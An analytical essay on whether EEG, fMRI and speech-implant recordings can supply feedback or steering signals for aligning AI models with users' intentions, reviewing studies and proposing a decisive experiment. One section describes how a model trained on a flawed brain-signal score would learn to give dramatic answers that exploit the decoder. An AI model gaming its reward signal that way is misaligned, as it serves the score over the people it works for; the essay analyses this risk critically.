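A decoder with 80% accuracy makes 20 mistakes per 100 images, but which kind of mistake is more common depends on how often people are satisfied with the images. The table applies to a decoder that is equally accurate for good and bad images.

| Per 100 images | If 90 satisfy the user | If 30 satisfy the user |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory images that the loop revises | 18 | 6 |
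| Unsatisfactory images that the loop accepts | 2 | 14 |
| Total mistakes by the loop | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes if the system accepts every image | 10 | 70 |

When only 30 of 100 images are satisfactory, the decoder is very useful, because accepting everything would leave the user with 70 bad images. When 90 are satisfactory, the decoder makes twice as many mistakes as a system that accepts every image. It sends 26 images for revision, 18 of which were already satisfactory. Each unnecessary revision takes time and may replace an image the user liked with a worse one.

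Developers could reduce needless revisions by requiring stronger evidence of dissatisfaction. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, which suits the balanced data they trained on. As image models improve and more first attempts succeed, the EEG loop would become less useful unless the threshold changed.

### What EEG adds to pressing a button

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the button press was the ground truth, and the EEG decoder predicted it imperfectly. If the two answers are equally common, a press conveys one bit of information, while an 80% accurate decoder conveys about 0.28 bits. The EEG also required a 64-channel cap and a recording session of about 90 minutes. For a healthy person sitting at a computer, a button is clearly the better source of this kind of feedback, so EEG needs to offer something that a button doesn't.

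**People who cannot speak or move.** Zhang and colleagues designed their interface for people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Helping them is the best reason to develop EEG feedback, since even an unreliable signal is valuable to someone who has no other. But all ten volunteers were healthy, and the method used their button presses to label the decoder's training data and to determine which two seconds of EEG to use. Someone who cannot press a button would need another way to provide the labels and timing.

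Many people with ALS can still control their eyes, so a fair test would compare EEG with an eye tracker that lets them choose "yes" or "no". People who can choose words with their eyes can also explain what is wrong with a picture, which is information a satisfaction decoder cannot provide. EEG feedback would be most useful for people who have also lost reliable eye control, but none of these experiments included them.

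**Feedback without effort.** Kim argues that pressing buttons and comparing options burdens people and interrupts what they are doing. People do seem reluctant to give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users ever press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. A passive signal such as EEG could include the rest if they were willing to wear a cap.

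Good evidence shows that people produce error-related potentials without trying, but there is much less evidence that EEG can capture a considered opinion from someone who isn't trying to form one. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers knew that they had to rate every image, and Mihić Zidar and colleagues told theirs to mentally evaluate each cursor movement. In both cases, EEG could replace the button press, but people would still have to make the judgment, which is probably the more tiring part. Because boredom and a heavy workload weaken error-related potentials, the signal may also be least reliable when people would most like to avoid giving feedback.

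Chang and colleagues tested a cheaper source of passive feedback. They recruited 59 online workers to ask chatbots about topics of their choice, recorded their mouse movements, and tracked their gaze by webcam. In 695 of the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. A model given only the text predicted their choices with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%, with the mouse data contributing more.

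That gain may be somewhat inflated, because Chang and colleagues selected the most useful features using all their data, including the test cases. It also can't be compared directly with the 80.7% from EEG, since it is harder to predict which of two competent answers someone will prefer than to detect that they noticed the wrong number of coins in a picture. But the workers expressed real preferences about answers to their own questions, and they needed only an ordinary computer. An EEG system for effortless feedback should have to predict preferences better than mouse and webcam data do, for the same people and the same answers.

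Raters may be polite, careless or paid to give a particular answer, and Donoso's proposal to add a brain signal to ratings depends partly on the hope that brain signals are harder to fake. None of these experiments tested that hope. Their decoders learned to reproduce button presses or labels, so whenever the EEG did not match the button press or label, the researchers counted the EEG as wrong. A decoder trained on polite ratings may learn to predict those ratings instead of the raters' real reactions. Gherman and Zander could not separate agreement from disagreement, which is also discouraging because their participants had strong views and no reason to hide them.

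An experiment could create a known difference between what people think and what they report. Volunteers would first rate a set of images honestly to provide training data for an EEG decoder. They would then see new images and be paid to approve of certain ones, regardless of their opinion. Later, with no money at stake, they would choose which of those images to keep. If the decoder predicted these choices better than the paid ratings did, the EEG would have revealed opinions missing from the ratings. Whether momentary approval is what alignment needs would remain a separate question. The researchers would also have to check that the decoder still improved predictions after controlling for the images themselves, since it might only be detecting which pictures were well made.

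## Whether recordings contain the intentions that alignment needs

The EEG satisfaction decoders estimated people's opinions of pictures they had just seen, but an AI system that carries out tasks needs to know more. Suppose a traveller has told an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Oslo. She is reading a list of prices, they annoy her, and she is about to say "book it". She also plans to attend a meeting at nine the next morning, which the cheapest flight would make her miss. And if she thought about it, she would agree that saving 40 euros isn't worth a night in an airport. All of these are in some sense on her mind, but recordings reveal some of them much better than others.

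| State | In the example | What recordings can reveal today |
|---|---|---|
| What she perceives | The list of prices | The gist of a story or film, from fMRI |
| What she feels | Annoyance | Whether she is satisfied or has noticed a mistake, with frequent errors |
| What she is about to do | Say "book it" | Nearly every word she tries to say, from implants that very few people have |
| What she plans | To be at the meeting by nine | Fragments, if she rehearses the plan in words |
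| What she would endorse on reflection | Paying more for a better flight | Nothing that anyone has demonstrated |

The assistant most needs the last two, which are the hardest to decode.

### Decoding what people hear, see and imagine

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues recorded three people with fMRI while each listened to 16 hours of stories, then built a decoder for each person. A language model generated continuations of the text, and the decoder kept those that best matched the scans. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), the decoder captured the gist of a new story more often than its wording. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", which kept the topic but changed "I" to "she". In an instruction to an assistant, that kind of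 mistake could change who is supposed to do what.

The decoder's output also identified which of five short stories a person was imagining, and gave general descriptions of silent films. When listeners named animals or told themselves a different story, the decoder could no longer reproduce the story that was playing. The scans therefore depended on what people heard and also on what they attended to, which a transcript of the audio would not contain.

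Follow-up work used films to transfer a decoder to new people. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) quotes Huth's conclusion that what the researchers decode "isn't actually language" but something above it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to decode wishes that people haven't put into words. However, a person can imagine an event, such as a plane crash, without wanting it, and a decoder of meaning might produce the same description for a fear as for a hope.

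*BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) fed the scans directly into a language model. A small network, the brain adapter, turns each fMRI image into a list of numbers the same length as the one the model uses for an input token. Llama 2 receives these lists, then the text so far, and writes a continuation. Training changes only the adapter. This comes close to the map from brain to model that Thiergart and Dalrymple wanted to test, though the scans enter as extra input rather than changing the activations at a later layer.

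The control used the same system with scans from the wrong moments. In three datasets, with 5, 8 and 28 people, the correct scans made the true continuation more likely than the wrong ones did 65%, 79% and 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But the effect on the written text was small. In the dataset with the clearest advantage, the word error rate (the number of words that someone would have to change, add or remove, divided by the number of words in the true text) was 89.2% with the correct scans and 91.1% with the wrong ones. Human judges preferred the output from the correct scans 48% of the time and the control's 39% of the time, and couldn't tell the two apart in the remaining 13% of cases.

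The scans helped slightly more when the language model had given the true text a low probability, but the correlations were only 0.08 to 0.15. This pattern is useful for alignment because a model can already guess ordinary wishes. Ye and colleagues suggest that such a system could give richer feedback than ratings, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. But the system was trained to predict the text that people were hearing or reading. Its feedback would therefore indicate which words a person had perceived, not what she wanted, because the traveller perceives the word "cheapest" whether or not she cares about price.

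Two other studies extend what researchers can decode, but neither comes closer to decoding what a person wants. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used EEG and MEG from 723 people reading or listening to a total of five million words. They found words easier to decode from MEG than EEG, and from reading than listening. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) generated text descriptions of videos that people watched or recalled during fMRI. Participants followed written prompts specifying which video to recall, and Horikawa leaves mind wandering and dreams to future work. He describes the method as an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of what is in someone's mind.

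### Decoding words that people try to say

Implants give much better results, because they record from the part of the brain that controls speech while a person tries to speak. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder estimates which speech sound he is trying to make, and a language model turns the sounds into words. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job, and communicated at an average of 56 words a minute.

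In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use such a system by imagining speech without trying to move. They recorded from four people, including the same man. The table compares their results with his and with those of an earlier system described in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026).

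| Speech and year | People tested | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted, 2023 | 1 | 50 words | 9.1% |
| Attempted, 2023 | 1 | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| Attempted aloud, 2026 | 1 | 125,000 words | Under 1% |
| Attempted silently, 2026 | 1 | 125,000 words | 3.5% |
| Inner, 2025 | 3 | 50 words | 14% to 33% |
| Inner, 2025 | 2 | 125,000 words | 26% to 54% |

All of these figures come from only three people, who repeated or imagined sentences that the researchers gave them. The number is this small because the person in the 2023 tests and the man in the 2026 tests were also in the inner speech study.

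Everyday conversation was harder to decode. The man marked 53% of his 183,060 sentences as completely correct, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct, including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Because the decoder uses a language model to select words, even a badly wrong sentence can be fluent, and only the speaker knows what he meant. An assistant that acted on the decoded text before he could correct it would sometimes follow instructions he hadn't given.

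### Why the right words are not enough

A perfect speech decoder would give the assistant the same sentence the user could have typed, such as "book the cheapest flight to Oslo", and the assistant would still know nothing about the meeting. Decoding speech recovers words from someone who can't speak, but it doesn't solve the alignment problem, which is working out what to do with those words.

"Intent" also has a narrower meaning in this field. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, distinguish decoding the motor signals for speech from decoding meaning. Motor signals mostly accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, whereas the brain represents meaning whether or not a person wants to communicate. Motor decoding therefore captures the intent to say something, but not the purpose of saying it.

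Kunz and colleagues found this intent as a direction in the recordings. People attempted or imagined the same seven words in random order, and the researchers compared the average activity:

m = mean(attempted) − mean(imagined)

This direction is a difference of means, as in steering, but computed from brain recordings instead of model activations. When the researchers removed it, a classifier could still identify the word about as well, but became much worse at telling whether the person had attempted or imagined saying it. So the brain signal for intending to say a word aloud is separable from the signal for the word itself. This is useful for deciding when an assistant should listen, but not for interpreting the request.

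Inner speech could reveal more if the traveller happened to be thinking "I have to be there by nine". Kunz and colleagues looked for this kind of thought in several tasks. In one, a participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. A decoder could identify each direction in the sequence better than chance from activity in a speech area, although nobody had asked her to use words. It failed when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a drawn path of three lines. Telling her to memorise the arrows verbally strengthened the signal. The electrodes seem to have picked up her plan only because she was repeating something like "up, right, up". A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only while moving.

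In another task, two people counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. Open-ended thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the sentences were gibberish. The researchers point out that many people may not think in a stream of complete sentences, in which case better electrodes in the speech area would not find such a stream.

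Another obstacle is the lack of correct answers to train a decoder on. When people listen to a story, researchers know which words they heard and when. For attempted speech, researchers can display a sentence and ask the person to say it. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that inner speech is harder because researchers must distinguish the thought from the cue that prompted it. Goals are harder still, because the labels would have to be either goals researchers assigned or participants' own reports. A decoder trained on many reports might average out careless mistakes, but it would also learn any mistake people make consistently, such as claiming to care only about price.

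A judgement on reflection doesn't exist yet when the recording takes place. If the traveller hasn't considered the night in the airport, her brain can't contain her verdict on it. A recording might still help predict that verdict, as might her past bookings, but this would be forecasting what she will think rather than decoding what she thinks now.

### A momentary reaction may not be a considered judgement

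The traveller might flinch at the price of the direct flight and still be glad a week later that she paid it. An assistant trained on her immediate reactions would keep booking flights she later regrets. Better decoding alone can't fix this. Suppose her immediate reactions agree with her later judgements 70% of the time, and a decoder reads those reactions with 80% accuracy and random errors. Its output would match her later judgements in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases. A perfect decoder would raise this only to 70%.

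The thumbs-up button has the same problem. Researchers could also train a decoder to predict the later judgement directly, by asking people a week afterwards and using their answers as labels. Some early reactions might be informative. For example, unease about a plan might predict regret better than pleasure predicts satisfaction. The decoder would still have to improve on predictions based on the person's words and past choices. Until someone shows that it does, an assistant that detects a strong reaction would do better to ask the person about it than to change a booking.

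### People disagree, so someone must choose whose brain counts

Two people can understand a proposal equally well and want opposite things, and no brain recording can show whose wishes should prevail. Developers who train a model on ratings already have to decide whose opinions to include and how to combine them. They would have to make the same decision with brain recordings, but it would be harder to see.

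Suppose a proposal passes if people's signals add up to more than zero, and it produces a signal of +4 in one person and −2 in another. The total is +2, so the proposal passes. But the size of a signal also depends on the skull, the sensors and how well they fit. Researchers often correct for this by dividing each person's signals by their usual spread. If the spread is 4 for the first person and 1 for the second, the corrected signals are +1 and −2, and the proposal fails. The correction is a sensible way to remove differences between sensors, but here it also makes a moral assumption that the recordings cannot confirm, which is that everyone's reactions are equally strong on average.

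The participants in these studies also aren't representative. The implant trials recruited people with severe paralysis or speech loss, and members of the laboratory supplied data for Tang's decoder. Recruiting this way is fine for studying how speech works, but it would be a poor way to choose whose values shape a widely used AI system.

The objection is weaker for a personal assistant, because the user's own brain is the obvious one to record. But it still applies when the task affects someone else. If the traveller is booking for five colleagues, her satisfaction doesn't show what they want. Recordings could at best be one source of evidence within a procedure that people had already agreed on, just as ballots are useful only once there are rules for counting them.

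### A brain cannot flag an error its owner misses

If an AI system writes a long program with a subtle security flaw and the reviewer doesn't notice it, her brain produces no error-related potential for a decoder to detect. Suppose she notices 30 of 100 flaws and the decoder detects 90% of those, so it flags 27. If the work becomes so difficult that she notices only five, even a perfect decoder can flag at most five. Brain feedback therefore gets weaker as AI work moves beyond what people can check, which is when developers most need effective supervision.

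Brains may register some problems before people can report them. A reviewer may feel that a passage is odd without knowing why, and a decoder could mark it for a second look. Researchers could test this by planting errors in documents and checking whether the recordings distinguish the errors reviewers miss from correct passages. Even if they did, this would help only with errors near the limit of the reviewer's understanding, because a flaw that depends on mathematics she has never learned would leave no trace in her recordings.

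A more promising reply is to use recordings to help specify the goal at the start. People often know what they want from a program even when they can't check the code, so this use would not depend on anyone's ability to find mistakes. Someone or something else would still have to check that the program achieved the goal. Developers could also break the work into pieces small enough for people to judge, which would make brain feedback possible again, but would make ordinary ratings possible too.

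### A system may learn to produce the signal

Suppose a decoder meant to measure satisfaction instead adds satisfaction and half of surprise, because surprising answers were often satisfying in its training data. It gives a score of 6 to a plain answer with a satisfaction of 6 and no surprise, but 6.5 to a dramatic answer with a satisfaction of 4 and a surprise of 5. A system trained on this score will learn to give dramatic answers, and the harder it searches for high scores, the more often it will find answers that exploit the decoder's mistakes.

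Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, built a loop that optimises what people see in order to shift their EEG. Let g(u) be the EEG that an image u produces, f(g(u)) the features that a network extracts from it, and y the target features. The system searches for

u* = the image that maximises similarity(f(g(u)), y)

The method starts with random images, scores the EEG response to each, and becomes more likely to choose images similar to those that scored highest. A version with an image generator also creates new images by blending and altering the highest-scoring ones. The formula uses only the EEG and has no term for whether the viewer likes or benefits from the image.

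Most of the tests replaced the brain with a model that predicts EEG from images. Its predictions correlated with real EEG at about 0.33, compared with a cautious estimate of 0.39 for the noise ceiling. In one test, average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step. Picking the best step exaggerates the gain somewhat, but similarity had already reached 0.74 after the first step.

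Li and colleagues also ran the loop with ten people. Each memorised a target image, then looked at a series of images that the system adjusted using their EEG. Over ten rounds, participants rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. The researchers checked whether the EEG scores tracked these ratings in only six of the ten participants. They excluded the other four for poor recordings but documented no numerical threshold for doing so. In a separate task, the system raised people's average rating of how pleasant the images made them feel from 0.45 to 0.60. But participants' own ratings guided that loop, so it provides no evidence that EEG can steer emotion.

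The experiment is small and its purpose was harmless, but it shows that people can already build such a loop with an EEG cap and an image generator. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different images can produce similar EEG responses, which makes the objection serious. If a satisfying answer and a merely exciting one evoke the same pattern, a system that optimises the pattern will not favour the satisfying one.

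Any reward, including human ratings, has this weakness, but developers can partly defend against it. They can penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as Donoso's formula does, and retrain the decoder on reactions to the model's newest outputs. They can also judge success by a measure not used in training, such as whether people keep using the answers a month later. The safest option may be to use the brain signal only to check the model, because a model can't learn to exploit a score that plays no part in its training.

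A steering direction derived once from recordings carries less of this risk because the model isn't continually searching for ways to raise a score. Xiao and colleagues' step-by-step search is closer to MindPilot, since an activation can match a scan better without representing what the person was thinking.

### More neurons and the damage from recording them

Better hardware would help with some of these problems. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated from about six decades of experiments that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 7.4 years. The man in Card's study has 256 electrodes, and one participant in Kunz's study has 384. Growing from 256 channels to a million would take about 12 doublings, or 88 years at that rate. The estimate is old and comes mostly from animal experiments, so it is a rough guide to human implants, which could improve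 faster if companies invest heavily in them.

Inserting electrodes also kills neurons. The neuroscientist Markus Meister proposed a "butcher number", the number of neurons a probe destroys for each one it records. Rough estimates are about 200 for the kind of array used in these speech trials and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a much thinner probe with limited use in people so far. At 200, a few hundred electrodes destroy tens of thousands of neurons, a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion. But a method with that number could never record more than one neuron in 201, because the other 200 would be dead. Recording a large share of anyone's brain would need something other than today's electrodes, such as light or ultrasound. Both have limits, and light, for example, doesn't reach far because it scatters in tissue.

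How much the number of electrodes matters depends on the kind of intention. Card's 256 electrodes were enough to decode attempted words almost perfectly because they were in the right place and the researchers knew which words the participant was trying to say. Nobody knows where to put electrodes to record a considered judgement about a flight, or has a large set of recordings labelled with such judgements to train on. A million electrodes would make that research easier, but researchers would still need another way to get the labels.

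### Privacy and consent

Tang's original decoders needed many hours of cooperation from each person and didn't work on anyone else. That protection has weakened. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth tested decoders trained on other people and transferred to a new participant. By 2025, the transfer needed only about an hour of scanning while the new participant watched silent films. Airhart reports that participants must still cooperate and can make the results unusable by thinking about something else.

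Speech implants need different safeguards, since Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech also picks up some inner speech. They trained another decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on existing recordings but hasn't yet been tested live. For people who want to use inner speech, they added a lock that opens only when the user imagines a keyword. In a test with one participant, the system detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy. Card and colleagues let their participant turn on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving his data.

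These measures control which thoughts become words. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) argues that people also need protection from what others can infer about them without decoding their thoughts. For example, recordings from a speech implant might show that a disease is progressing. Ienca recommends consent for a specific purpose when thoughts are decoded, and limits on reusing data to protect against other inferences. Both would apply to a company that collected EEG from raters to train an AI system, because the same recordings could later help the company estimate the raters' attention, health or mood.

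Alignment research also conflicts with privacy in a way that medical implants mostly avoid. A speech implant should output only what its user means to say, so a lock that blocks everything else improves it. Brain feedback is meant to reveal what people have not said, and such a lock would block much of that. If the traveller is willing to reveal that she hates overnight layovers, she can usually tell the assistant. The recordings would be most useful for things she would gladly share but can't put into words or hasn't thought to mention. She can't easily consent to disclosing those one by one, because she doesn't know in advance what they are.

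## How the cases compare and what would count as evidence

None of the experiments so far has used a brain recording to help a model follow an intention its user left unstated. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* recorded EEG from 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that process images and text, and tested whether the EEG improved reward models. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) used EEG from the ZuCo corpus to fit a separate encoding model for each of 30 readers, but did not steer anything.

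| Study | Recording | Model | Where the brain data enter | Strongest control | Outcome | Does it bear on intentions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andric | MEG, 12 people | TinyLlama and two other small models | Steering direction | Direction from text | Word frequency | No |
| Short and colleagues | EEG, ZuCo readers | Llama-3.2-3B | Attention weights | Shuffled EEG | Reading comprehension | No |
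| Xiao and colleagues | fMRI, 10 people | Ten models, up to 72 billion parameters | Changed activations; extra training reward | Random signals | Logic problems | No |
| Karpov and colleagues | fMRI of moral judgements | Four BERT-family models | Training target | Training without scans | Moral classification | Indirectly |
| Moussa and colleagues | fMRI, 8 people | Three speech models | Training target | Scrambled recordings | Speech tasks | No |
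| Merlin and Toneva | fMRI, 8 and 6 people | BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B | Reversed training target | Scrambled recordings | Language tasks | No |
| Harada and Oseki | EEG, 12 people | GPT-2-large | Training labels | Decoder with text only | Positive film reviews | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG, 10 people | Seven image models | Decision to revise | First image | Satisfaction with images | Partly |
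| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | EEG, 21 people | Reward models | Extra input | Reward models without EEG | Prediction of preferences | Partly |
| Subramanian and colleagues | EEG, 30 people | Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Encoding model only | Shuffled EEG | Prediction of EEG | No |

Most of these studies reused recordings that other researchers had made for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues and *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* are the exceptions, because they recorded people forming opinions of an AI system's output.

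The studies differ most in their controls, and most of those with the best controls measured outcomes unrelated to intentions. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* had both a relevant outcome and a demanding baseline. Real EEG did better than noise, but adding it to the reward models did not beat the reward models alone. That analysis was exploratory and doesn't rule out a benefit, but this negative result is still the most relevant one in the table.

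### Six tests and the cases that pass them

The tests below run from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What the brain signal must do | Cases that pass | Cases that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beat random and shuffled recordings | Short and colleagues; Moussa and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues, Harada and Oseki and *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* against random signals or noise | Andric used only random directions; Karpov and colleagues found no reliable gain |
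| 2. Beat what text can supply | Harada and Oseki, for the decoder only | Andric had mixed results; *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* found no gain |
| 3. Beat human labels bought for the same money | None | Nobody has tested this |
| 4. Hold for new people, tasks and larger models | Xiao and colleagues, in part | Andric's frequency axis had no effect in GPT-2 |
| 5. Improve an alignment outcome | None | Zhang and colleagues did not separate the EEG from the extra attempts |
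| 6. Keep doing so when a model is optimised against the signal | None | Nobody has tested this |

### Beating noise and text

To pass the first test, a brain-derived direction has to beat many directions made from fake recordings. Yang, Jiang and colleagues use a text version of this control in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). They divide the training examples at random instead of by concept, then compute an ordinary difference of means. With brain data, researchers can use rotated recordings as the control. If they made 99 of them and the real recording had no link to the text, the direction from the real recording would beat all 99 control directions only about once in 100 experiments.

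Passing this test for prediction is not enough to show that brain recordings can steer a model. Subramanian and colleagues predicted the power of fast EEG waves in held-out sentences with a rank correlation of 0.183, which fell to 0.001 when they scrambled the pairing of words and EEG. The link is real but accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks, and nobody has steered a model with these directions.

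Whether a brain-derived steering direction outperforms a text-derived one depends heavily on which text method researchers choose. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared four text methods on the same multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the difference of means scored 90% and the other three scored between 62% and 82%. A brain-derived direction could therefore beat one of the weaker methods and still do worse than the difference of means.

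Comparing methods at a single strength can also mislead. Suppose a brain-derived direction raises the target behaviour by 0.6 points with side effects of 0.05, while a text-derived one raises it by 0.9 with side effects of 0.12. The brain-derived direction has smaller side effects at these strengths, but the text-derived one is better if it still raises the behaviour by 0.7 when turned down until its side effects are also 0.05. Yang and colleagues therefore vary the strength of each adjustable method and plot the intended effect against side effects on fluency, general abilities, safety and truthfulness. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma models, and no form of activation steering achieved a stronger effect than prompting without more side effects overall. Researchers therefore need to compare a brain-derived direction with a prompt as well as with another vector.

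Andric's results should be plotted this way. The brain axis changed word frequency less than the difference of means did, but only the brain axis had a significant effect on predictability, making the text easier to predict (d = −0.22). This favours the brain axis if the difference remains when both directions change word frequency equally.

Researchers also have to choose the steering strength before the final test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* evaluates each method at one fixed setting across all situations, because a user wouldn't know the right setting for each in advance.

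### What the scanner money could buy

Thiergart and Dalrymple's Manifund budget includes $16,500 for 25 scanner hours at $660 an hour. The same money would buy 550 hours of labelling at the $30 an hour they planned to pay participants.

If a judgement takes one minute, those 550 hours produce 33,000 labels, while 25 hours in the scanner produce 1,500 scanned judgements. Each scanned judgement therefore costs as much as 22 ordinary ones, before the participant's pay. For a judgement that people broadly share, averaging 22 independent ratings reduces the random error to about a fifth of that in a single rating. To learn one person's wishes, researchers could instead ask that person 22 more questions. To justify its cost, a scan would have to be more informative than either alternative.

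Public recordings cost almost nothing to reuse, so they suit early experiments, but a larger project would have to pay for new ones. EEG has no scanner fee, so the main cost is people's time. Each trial in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues took about 28 seconds. If someone without an EEG cap could rate an image in seven seconds, a session of the same length would yield four times as many ratings.

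Xiao and colleagues came closest to this test with their computer-generated problems, but they gave the same extra problems to the versions with and without scans. An equal-cost comparison would give extra labels, possibly many thousands, only to the version without scans.

### New people, new tasks and larger models

A direction meant for everyone has to work for people whose brains nobody recorded. Xiao and colleagues have the best evidence of generality so far. Their training gains extended to the largest models they tried and to FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in ordinary language. Adding the participants who were worse at the task did not reduce performance. However, they did not repeat the procedure with a new group solving the same problems.

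Another difficulty is that larger models can outperform people. On the original problems, the participants averaged 86.4% correct, while the best model scored 97.1%. Brain scans can still help with the few problems that such a model gets wrong, but fewer of these remain as models improve.

A direction meant for one person has to work for that person on another day. Subramanian and colleagues found that a map fitted to one reader predicted that reader's responses with a correlation of 0.369 and other readers' responses with a correlation of 0.143. Maps fitted to the two halves of a session had a cosine similarity of 0.824. Both results are for pupil size, not EEG. The two halves of a session also share the same lighting, equipment and level of tiredness.

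Their main EEG result is also probably smaller than it looks. A single map for all 30 readers scored only 0.020, a ninth of the individual maps' score. When the researchers removed the effects of word length, frequency and similar features from each reader's EEG separately, the shared map rose to 0.057 and the individual maps fell to 0.169, which reduced the individual maps' advantage to threefold. This kind of correction usually also removes differences in people's average EEG power, which may have been what lowered the shared map's original score.

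### Benchmarks of intent-following

Researchers can already measure how well models handle unclear requests. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapts 48 tasks for AI agents, each with one complete version, which records what the task requires, and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. It pairs five models with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and runs each pairing three times on every version, for 20,160 runs. How often an agent asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so an experiment with brain data should use the same harness throughout.

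*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) tests whether a model responds equally well to differently worded requests with the same intent. This measures consistency, not correctness. An assistant that always booked the cheapest flight, however the traveller phrased her request, would be consistent even if that flight made her miss her meeting. Brain recordings are supposed to help with the reverse case, where two people use the same words but want different things.

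*IntentLens* (2026) summarises several benchmarks that pair ambiguous requests with pictures. In one, models used the picture to find the right meaning 53% of the time, compared with 89% for people. In another, which uses indirect requests such as "turn it off" in a room with several computers, models scored about 20 points lower than people. People did this without seeing anyone's brain activity, so better models could close these gaps without it too. A third benchmark found that asking for clarification helped more than any other method that doesn't change the model's weights, so brain signals need to be compared with simply asking the user.

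### A decisive experiment

The experiment needs short requests that mean different things to different people, such as "find me somewhere to stay in Lisbon". Researchers would first collect candidates, then drop any that more than half of a pilot group understood in the same way, because a model could do well on those by guessing the usual meaning.

In each trial, the participant reads a request and privately writes down what she would want from it, as a few requirements that someone else could check. She also writes down what another person might want instead. She writes the two in random order, and the model sees neither. Brains respond differently to words that a person has just used, so if she wrote only her own wish, the EEG might reveal the repeated words and not the wish. To give the wishes real consequences, the researchers carry out one of each participant's requests, up to a fixed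 cost.

The model then receives the bare request and lists four interpretations of it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) provides a suitable prompt, which asks for up to five precise reformulations that would lead to different answers. The participant reads them one at a time, in random order, while wearing an EEG cap and without pressing anything. A decoder estimates the probability pᵢ that interpretation i is the one she meant. With hᵢ for the model's activation on that interpretation, the steering direction is

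v = Σᵢ (pᵢ − ¼)hᵢ

If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the weights are 0.30 for the first interpretation and −0.10 for each of the others. The model answers the original request with v added to its activations. If all four probabilities are equal, v is zero and the model runs as usual.

| Arm | Information used besides the request |
|---|---|
| Request alone | None |
| Text | The interpretations and the participant's choices on earlier requests |
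| Text and gaze | The same, plus where and how long she looked |
| Text and shuffled EEG | The same as the text arm, plus EEG from her other trials |
| Text and real EEG | The same as the text arm, plus EEG from this trial |
| Choice | The interpretation she picks after reading all four |
| Question | Her typed answer to one question from the model |

The researchers run every request through every arm, so each participant serves as her own control. When they shuffle the EEG, they swap only recordings made at the same position in the reading order, which preserves any effect of tiredness or of reading an interpretation first. They also run a version of each decoder arm that puts the most probable interpretation into the prompt. If that version works and the steered one doesn't, the EEG is useful but steering is the wrong way to apply it.

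Each participant completes 60 requests on one day, and her choices provide labels for the decoder. She completes another 40, on different topics, on a second day. The researchers fix the decoder, the layer and the steering strength before the second day. The main outcome is the share of answers that meet every requirement she wrote down, as checked by two judges who don't know which arm produced each answer. A week later, she looks at a sample of the answers and says which she would still use.

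A few of the interpretations, such as a hotel in Porto, plainly contradict the request. They are included to check that the equipment works. If the decoder misses even these, a negative result is only weak evidence about intentions.

### How many people it needs

The main comparison is between real and shuffled EEG. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5% threshold, the number of participants is roughly

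n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (s²/m + τ²) / d²

where m is the number of test requests per person, s² is the variance of the difference on a single request, and τ is how much the true benefit varies between people. Take d as 5 percentage points, since a smaller gain would hardly justify wearing a cap. Suppose that only the real EEG succeeds on 15% of requests and only the shuffled EEG on 10%. Then s² is 0.25 − 0.05², or 0.2475. With 40 requests and a τ of 8 points, n comes to 53. Recruiting 60 people would allow for dropouts.

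These assumptions are guesses, and a pilot study should replace them with measured values. Doubling the requests to 80 per person would reduce the number of participants needed only to 40, because people would still differ from one another. Detecting a gain of 2 points, about what Xiao and colleagues found for logic problems, would take about 330 people. With ten participants, as in several existing studies, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of more than 11 points.

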